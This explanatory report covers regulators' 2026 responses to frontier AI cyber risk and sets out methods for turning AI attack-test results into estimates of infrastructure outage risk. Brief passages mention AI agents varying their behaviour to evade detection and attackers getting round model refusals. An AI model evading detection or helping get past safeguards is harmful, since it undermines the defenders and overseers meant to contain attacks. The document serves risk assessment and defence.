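Financial authorities reacted quickly after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reports that in May the FSB's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, asked Anthropic to brief FSB members on the model, and that the company agreed.

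In the same month, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement to British firms. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reports that the three institutions encouraged firms to use automated defences that can match the speed of AI attacks, and to track flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software more closely.

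In June the FSB consulted on financial firms' own use of AI. Its non-binding proposals include human approval for high-risk actions such as payments above a set size, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The newspaper also cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial respondents were already piloting or using AI agents. An intruder who gains control of an agent authorised to make payments might not need to reach the payment terminal.

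The European Systemic Risk Board's July paper was the most pessimistic. The board expects attackers to have a "decisive short to medium-term advantage" and says no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists. It also complains that European banks could not count on having the same tools as their attackers. By its account, Anthropic had extended its restricted programme to some EU institutions and then withdrawn its latest models, citing American export controls.

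At the end of August, Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned about both frontier AI and a disorderly fall in markets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his advice that firms should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. He also advised preparing for several firms, or a supplier they share, failing at once. This advice is sensible whatever AI turns out to be capable of, because a bank that can rebuild its records recovers from data-wiping malware in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

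The authorities have mostly issued briefings, guidance and warnings, and their evidence is about finding flaws and breaking into office networks. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance* reported in September that software companies were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

Banks take time to test software changes because a bad one can stop payments. The European Systemic Risk Board expects more accidental outages if banks have to install patches within hours.

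## Combining step results into a judgement of risk

None of the AI tests described so far covers every step from a software flaw to a lasting outage. Estimating how likely such an outage is therefore means combining results for separate steps, and the obvious way of doing this can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Multiplying the links

If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the chance of the first step succeeding, times the chance of the second given that the first has succeeded, and so on. Suppose someone attacking the invented water utility has a 60 per cent chance of getting a working exploit, then a 50 per cent chance of getting through the office network, a 30 per cent chance of reaching the control system, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a lasting outage. The whole attack has a 1.8 per cent chance of success.

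If a new AI model made the exploit certain, the figure would rise only to 3 per cent. Making the lasting outage certain would raise it to 9 per cent, because that step started with a lower probability. Most published tests cover the early steps, so they provide little evidence about the steps where an improvement could matter most.

The victim's setup can affect the result more than the model does. If the utility has connected a controller directly to the internet, the attacker can skip the first three steps and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. An alternative route also helps the attacker. For example, an independent 50 per cent chance of logging in with a stolen password raises the chance of getting past the first step from 60 to 80 per cent.

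Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps gives the chance of the whole attack only if each rate is measured given that the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, testers measure the steps on different systems and start each test from a clean position. In a real attack, each step starts from the conditions the previous one left. The intruder may have a less useful account than the testers would have supplied, or may have already set off an alarm, but may also have found a document that makes the next step easier. Multiplying scores from separate tests can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

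### Easy targets and second attempts

Multiplying average success rates causes a larger error. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the weaker half of targets and 10 per cent of the time at the stronger half. The average success rate for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 per cent. But the attack succeeds at 72.9 per cent of the weaker targets and 0.1 per cent of the stronger ones, so its overall success rate is 36.5 per cent.

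The shortcut fails because an attacker who gets past the first link is probably at a weak target. Of those attackers, 82 per cent pass the second link, and 89 per cent of those who pass the second also pass the third. Multiplying these two rates by the 50 per cent who pass the first link gives the right answer. A similar effect may explain why most models on RangeBench did better at later machines than at the first.

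In this example, even the correct average doesn't match the risk to any real target. Nearly all the successes are against the weakly defended half, so a single figure for "utilities" would overstate the risk to the well-defended ones and understate it for the others. Separate figures for, say, village pumping stations and national grid operators would be more useful.

Attackers can also try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that the victim stops the attacker for good after a failed attempt. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes being stopped, and is back at the start. The chance of eventual success, *S*, therefore satisfies

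*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table applies this to a single link with a 30 per cent success rate and to the four-link attack on the utility.

| Chance of being stopped after each failure | One link at 30% | Four links, starting again after any failure | Four links, repeating only the failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
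| 20% | 68% | 8.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 46% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Attackers eventually succeed if nobody stops them, however unskilled they are. When defenders have a 20 per cent chance of stopping them, attackers who can stay in the network after a failure are more than three times as likely to succeed as those who can't. Persistence therefore matters more than its position as half of one link suggests.

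Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that governments and companies should prioritise detecting AI agents, because even modest improvements could sharply reduce attackers' success. The formula supports this for unreliable attackers. If an attacker succeeds in 1.8 per cent of attempts and has to start again after each failure, raising the chance of being stopped from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the chance of eventual success from 65 to 27 per cent. If the attacker succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, the same improvement cuts it only from 98 to 90 per cent. Improving detection therefore reduces attackers' success by less as models become more reliable, unless the improvement is much larger. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to vary their behaviour, which would make them harder to detect.

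The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If a 30 per cent score means that three networks in ten have a weakness the model can use, retrying on the other seven won't help. Testers can find out whether retrying helps by repeating runs on each of several targets. On some PLCBench targets, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so another attempt can overcome at least some of its failures.

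An attacker who doesn't care which utility is disrupted can also try one after another. If each attempt has a 1.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 utilities has about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the utilities don't share a contractor or supplier whose weaknesses affect them all.

### What ten runs can tell

All these calculations need success rates, which evaluators know only roughly. For three successes in ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 11 to 60 per cent using Wilson's method, which is standard. (A more cautious method gives the 7 to 65 per cent quoted earlier for Cooling Tower.) For six successes in ten, the interval is 31 to 83 per cent, which overlaps widely with the first.

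A score of zero from a few attempts also does not rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

The uncertainty grows when evaluators multiply results. Suppose the 60, 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the example each came from ten runs. The product is still 1.8 per cent, but a rough calculation gives a range from 0.3 to 10 per cent. For a single utility, that range extends from a remote possibility to a risk that would matter to its insurer.

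More runs would help, and they are affordable on a simulated network. Measuring a rate of around 30 per cent to within ten points takes about 80 runs, which would cost less than $7,000 at the roughly $85 AISI paid per run with Opus 4.6. It is harder to do many runs on real controllers, because a failed attempt can break them.

Even a thousand runs on Cooling Tower would give little idea of how a model would do on a plant with a different layout. To estimate that, evaluators need many different ranges, as in RangeBench, even if they run each one only a few times.

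### Why a score is not a bound

Larger samples also don't correct errors built into a test's design. Some design features make a model look less able than it is, while others make an attack look more effective than it would be.

| Feature of the test | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Understates ability | The model may run out of budget while still making progress |
| Weak harness | Understates ability | An attacker may have better tools and memory |
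| Refusals counted as failures | Understates ability | The model may have the skill, and an attacker may get round the refusal |
| No human help | Understates ability | One hint may get a stuck model past a hard step |
| No defenders | Overstates effect | Nobody investigates, blocks or repairs anything |
| Access given at the start | Overstates effect | The attacker would first have to break in |
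| Planted flaws | Overstates effect | A real target may have no weakness the model can find |
| Model told when it has succeeded | Overstates effect | An intruder may have to work this out alone |

The last row comes from AISI's own methods. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, with five runs per task. The models got automatic feedback on whether they had completed the task. An attacker who switches off a pump may get the same information from an operator's screen, but an attacker who leaves a dormant backdoor can't be sure it will work months later.

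McFadyen and colleagues mainly address the first row. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, they recommend publishing a curve of success against tokens used instead of a single score. The low end of the curve shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end shows what a state could do.

We cannot assume that the errors cancel out, because they affect different things and their sizes depend on the target. Suppose a model finishes 30 per cent of runs on an undefended range with a token cap, and would finish 60 per cent without the cap. At a small utility with an exposed login, no monitoring, and pumps that stay off once stopped, the chance of an outage might be close to 60 per cent, about twice the measured score. At a better-run utility, the break-in might work half the time, defenders might halve the success rate after that, and only one successful intrusion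 in five might lead to a lasting outage. Together these would reduce the 60 per cent to 3 per cent, a tenth of the measured score.

A score is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the chance of disruption, but it can be a lower bound on the model's ability at the tested task. A model that finishes a cyber range even once without cheating can do that task under those conditions. A failure doesn't show that it can't, because a larger budget or a better harness might have changed the result.

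### Adding up costs

When probabilities are unknown, evaluators can instead estimate how much work AI saves an attacker. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They think the main danger is that AI makes it easy to do what used to require months of expert work.

Their method has four stages. First, they assembled a set of typical attacks by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as Google's records of incidents. They compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Second, they identified the phases that had required the most time, effort or skill from attackers, partly by asking experts to estimate these demands for past attacks. Third, they chose tests for those phases. Finally, they used the results to judge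 where AI might reduce the time, effort or skill needed.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date, and allowed it only 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection and attribution, at 40 per cent, and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6 per cent. The team concluded that evaluators were concentrating on exploitation and neglecting evasion and persistence, which is still largely true.

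The total effort of an attack is the sum of the effort in each phase, whereas its probability of success is a product, so the longest phase matters most to the total effort. Suppose an attack on a plant takes 200 working days: 40 to get an exploit, 30 to get through the office network, and 130 to learn how the plant works and practise on similar equipment. A model that cuts the first phase to one day saves about a fifth of the work, while one that only halves the last phase saves about a third.

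The DeepMind basket leaves out most of that last phase. Its seven kinds of attack include phishing, malware and attacks that exploit newly discovered flaws, such as Stuxnet, but the techniques it lists for an attack's final phase are mostly ways of stealing data. To apply the method to power or water, researchers would have to add an attack that physically disrupts a plant, and estimate the cost of process knowledge and practice equipment. A lower cost makes attacks more likely, but researchers would still have to estimate how many more people would attack and what damage they would do.

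### Two modelled blackouts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimates expected harm per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI raised each factor by half, expected harm would be about five times as high. A model can therefore add a lot of risk without having a decisive effect on any one factor. A given percentage increase in the number of attackers also raises expected harm as much as the same percentage increase in their chance of success.

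Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps it needs. The steps come from MITRE's catalogue for office networks. Where the attacker can use either of two methods, they add the two probabilities and subtract the chance that both work. They assume that each step either succeeds or fails completely, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since an intruder may get in but leave traces that make a later step harder.

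Two of the nine scenarios are power cuts caused by highly capable, state-level attackers. In the smaller one, the attackers break into a regional distributor with about 500,000 customers and cut off power to tens of thousands of them for hours or days. In the larger one, they open breakers at about 30 substations of a major utility, cutting off power to about a million customers. Both scenarios are specific enough for an engineer to criticise, which is an advantage over a general warning about the grid.

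The weak part is the connection between AI tests and these outcomes. Experts had to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws in software. An expert therefore had to judge how much an AI's ability to find a flaw in a software library would help someone black out a city, and no one has data on that.

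Structured elicitation is the usual way to get useful numbers from experts in such a case. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. SaferAI's team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates, and some experts were inconsistent. One gave a value one-third of the starting figure, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

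Those nine people considered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the power cuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by playing five experts. One human specialist then looked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where the team had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

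The simulated experts' estimates also produced an odd result in two other scenarios, where expected harm fell when attackers got AI. The team attributes this partly to estimates that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. A narrow range can lower expected harm because of how the model averages quantities. It adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then divides by six. If damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, the average is $5 million. If an estimator lowers the maximum to $9 million, the average drops to $3 million, even though the most likely damage is the same. Rare disasters make up much of the risk to infrastructure, so a narrow range is a serious error there.

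The risk model's results suggest that AI would increase the number of attackers more at large power companies than at small ones, but would increase successful attacks more at the small ones. This fits the record of real incidents, many of which involved small sites. However, the results are largely one language model's opinion, and they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, that defenders don't improve, and that AI from 2025 is state of the art.

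Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The model is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks crews would restore power in two hours can adjust the damage estimate and see how much the result changes, which isn't possible when the risk is only described as "high".

### Comparing people with and without AI

Human-uplift studies could replace some of these guesses with measurements, especially if researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the two groups are otherwise similar. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges meant to represent the work of lower-skilled attackers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of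 novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant. Participants struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

AI may still have made a difference. If half the participants had AI and about half of all participants succeeded at a task, a trial of this size would detect a true difference of ten percentage points only about one time in four. It could detect almost nothing on the harder challenges, because a comparison requires at least some people to succeed.

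The result was also soon out of date. In their June follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without expertise. This may be partly because people use the systems differently. A novice in a trial has to understand the AI's advice and carry it out, while an agent does the work itself.

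IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports different results from a hacking competition, where Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. Unless the organisers assigned the agents at random, the teams that used them may already have differed from the others. The competition was also over by early March, and novices may do better with an agent that needs less direction.

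Trials of any size can test only AI that already exists. Murray and colleagues also point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which top state hackers attack real espionage targets. A realistic trial would be easier to run for an attack on a small water utility, because the attackers of concern include people with modest skills and a testbed could stand in for the pumping station. Such a trial would directly measure how many people could carry out an attack and how often they would succeed, which are two of the factors that SaferAI's team had to guess.

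### What the developers' thresholds ask for

AI companies have to decide what to do with a new model before anyone has settled these questions. Most describe a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which they apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six member companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It considers thresholds based on risk more direct, but too hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risks are uncertain.

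The table summarises some of these thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Company and level | What the model has to be able to do | Could exploits alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Yes |
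| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, develop working exploits for new flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Yes |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with chains of new exploits, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions | Possibly |
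| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No, someone has to estimate harm |
| Microsoft, High | Help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Possibly |

Only Microsoft's wording mentions critical infrastructure, and none of the five thresholds requires evidence that a model can interrupt a physical service. Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a statement about risk. Taken literally, it requires an estimate of how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do, so a benchmark score could not show whether a model has reached it.

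OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern hardened targets. This is a reasonable way to measure advanced skill, but it poorly reflects the recorded attacks on water utilities' exposed controllers. A model that helped thousands of novices find and switch off such controllers might do more harm than one that could break into a single well-defended grid operator. The model helping novices would qualify as High only if the weaknesses it used counted as "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

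The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies have broadly converged on two concerns: AI that significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that can carry out whole attacks by itself. It admits that nobody has defined "significantly". It also notes that the companies' frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may gain less from AI but can do the most harm. This is a serious omission for power grids, because state groups carried out most of the known cyberattacks that caused blackouts.

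The forum advises companies to weigh many results together, since a single test will rarely show that a model has crossed a threshold. It lists five abilities that would be strong indicators: planning attacks, finding and exploiting new flaws, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target without help. A company could test all five without using an industrial controller or involving an engineer. The forum says it is unclear what combination of evidence is enough.

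OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. In Irregular's tests on current products, Astra found new vulnerabilities and produced one working exploit, which is relevant to the first half of the Critical definition. But the definition requires exploits in many hardened systems, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's published results alone would therefore not clearly meet the threshold, so OpenAI presumably weighed other evidence or chose to be cautious.

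Irregular's results cover vulnerabilities and exploits but don't measure how long a service would be down, and the definition of Critical doesn't require that measurement. The Critical rating is therefore a good reason to expect more working exploits, including for products that utilities use. In the four-link example at the invented utility, more working exploits would raise the chance of a lasting outage from 1.8 to at most 3 per cent, unless the model was also better at the other three links.
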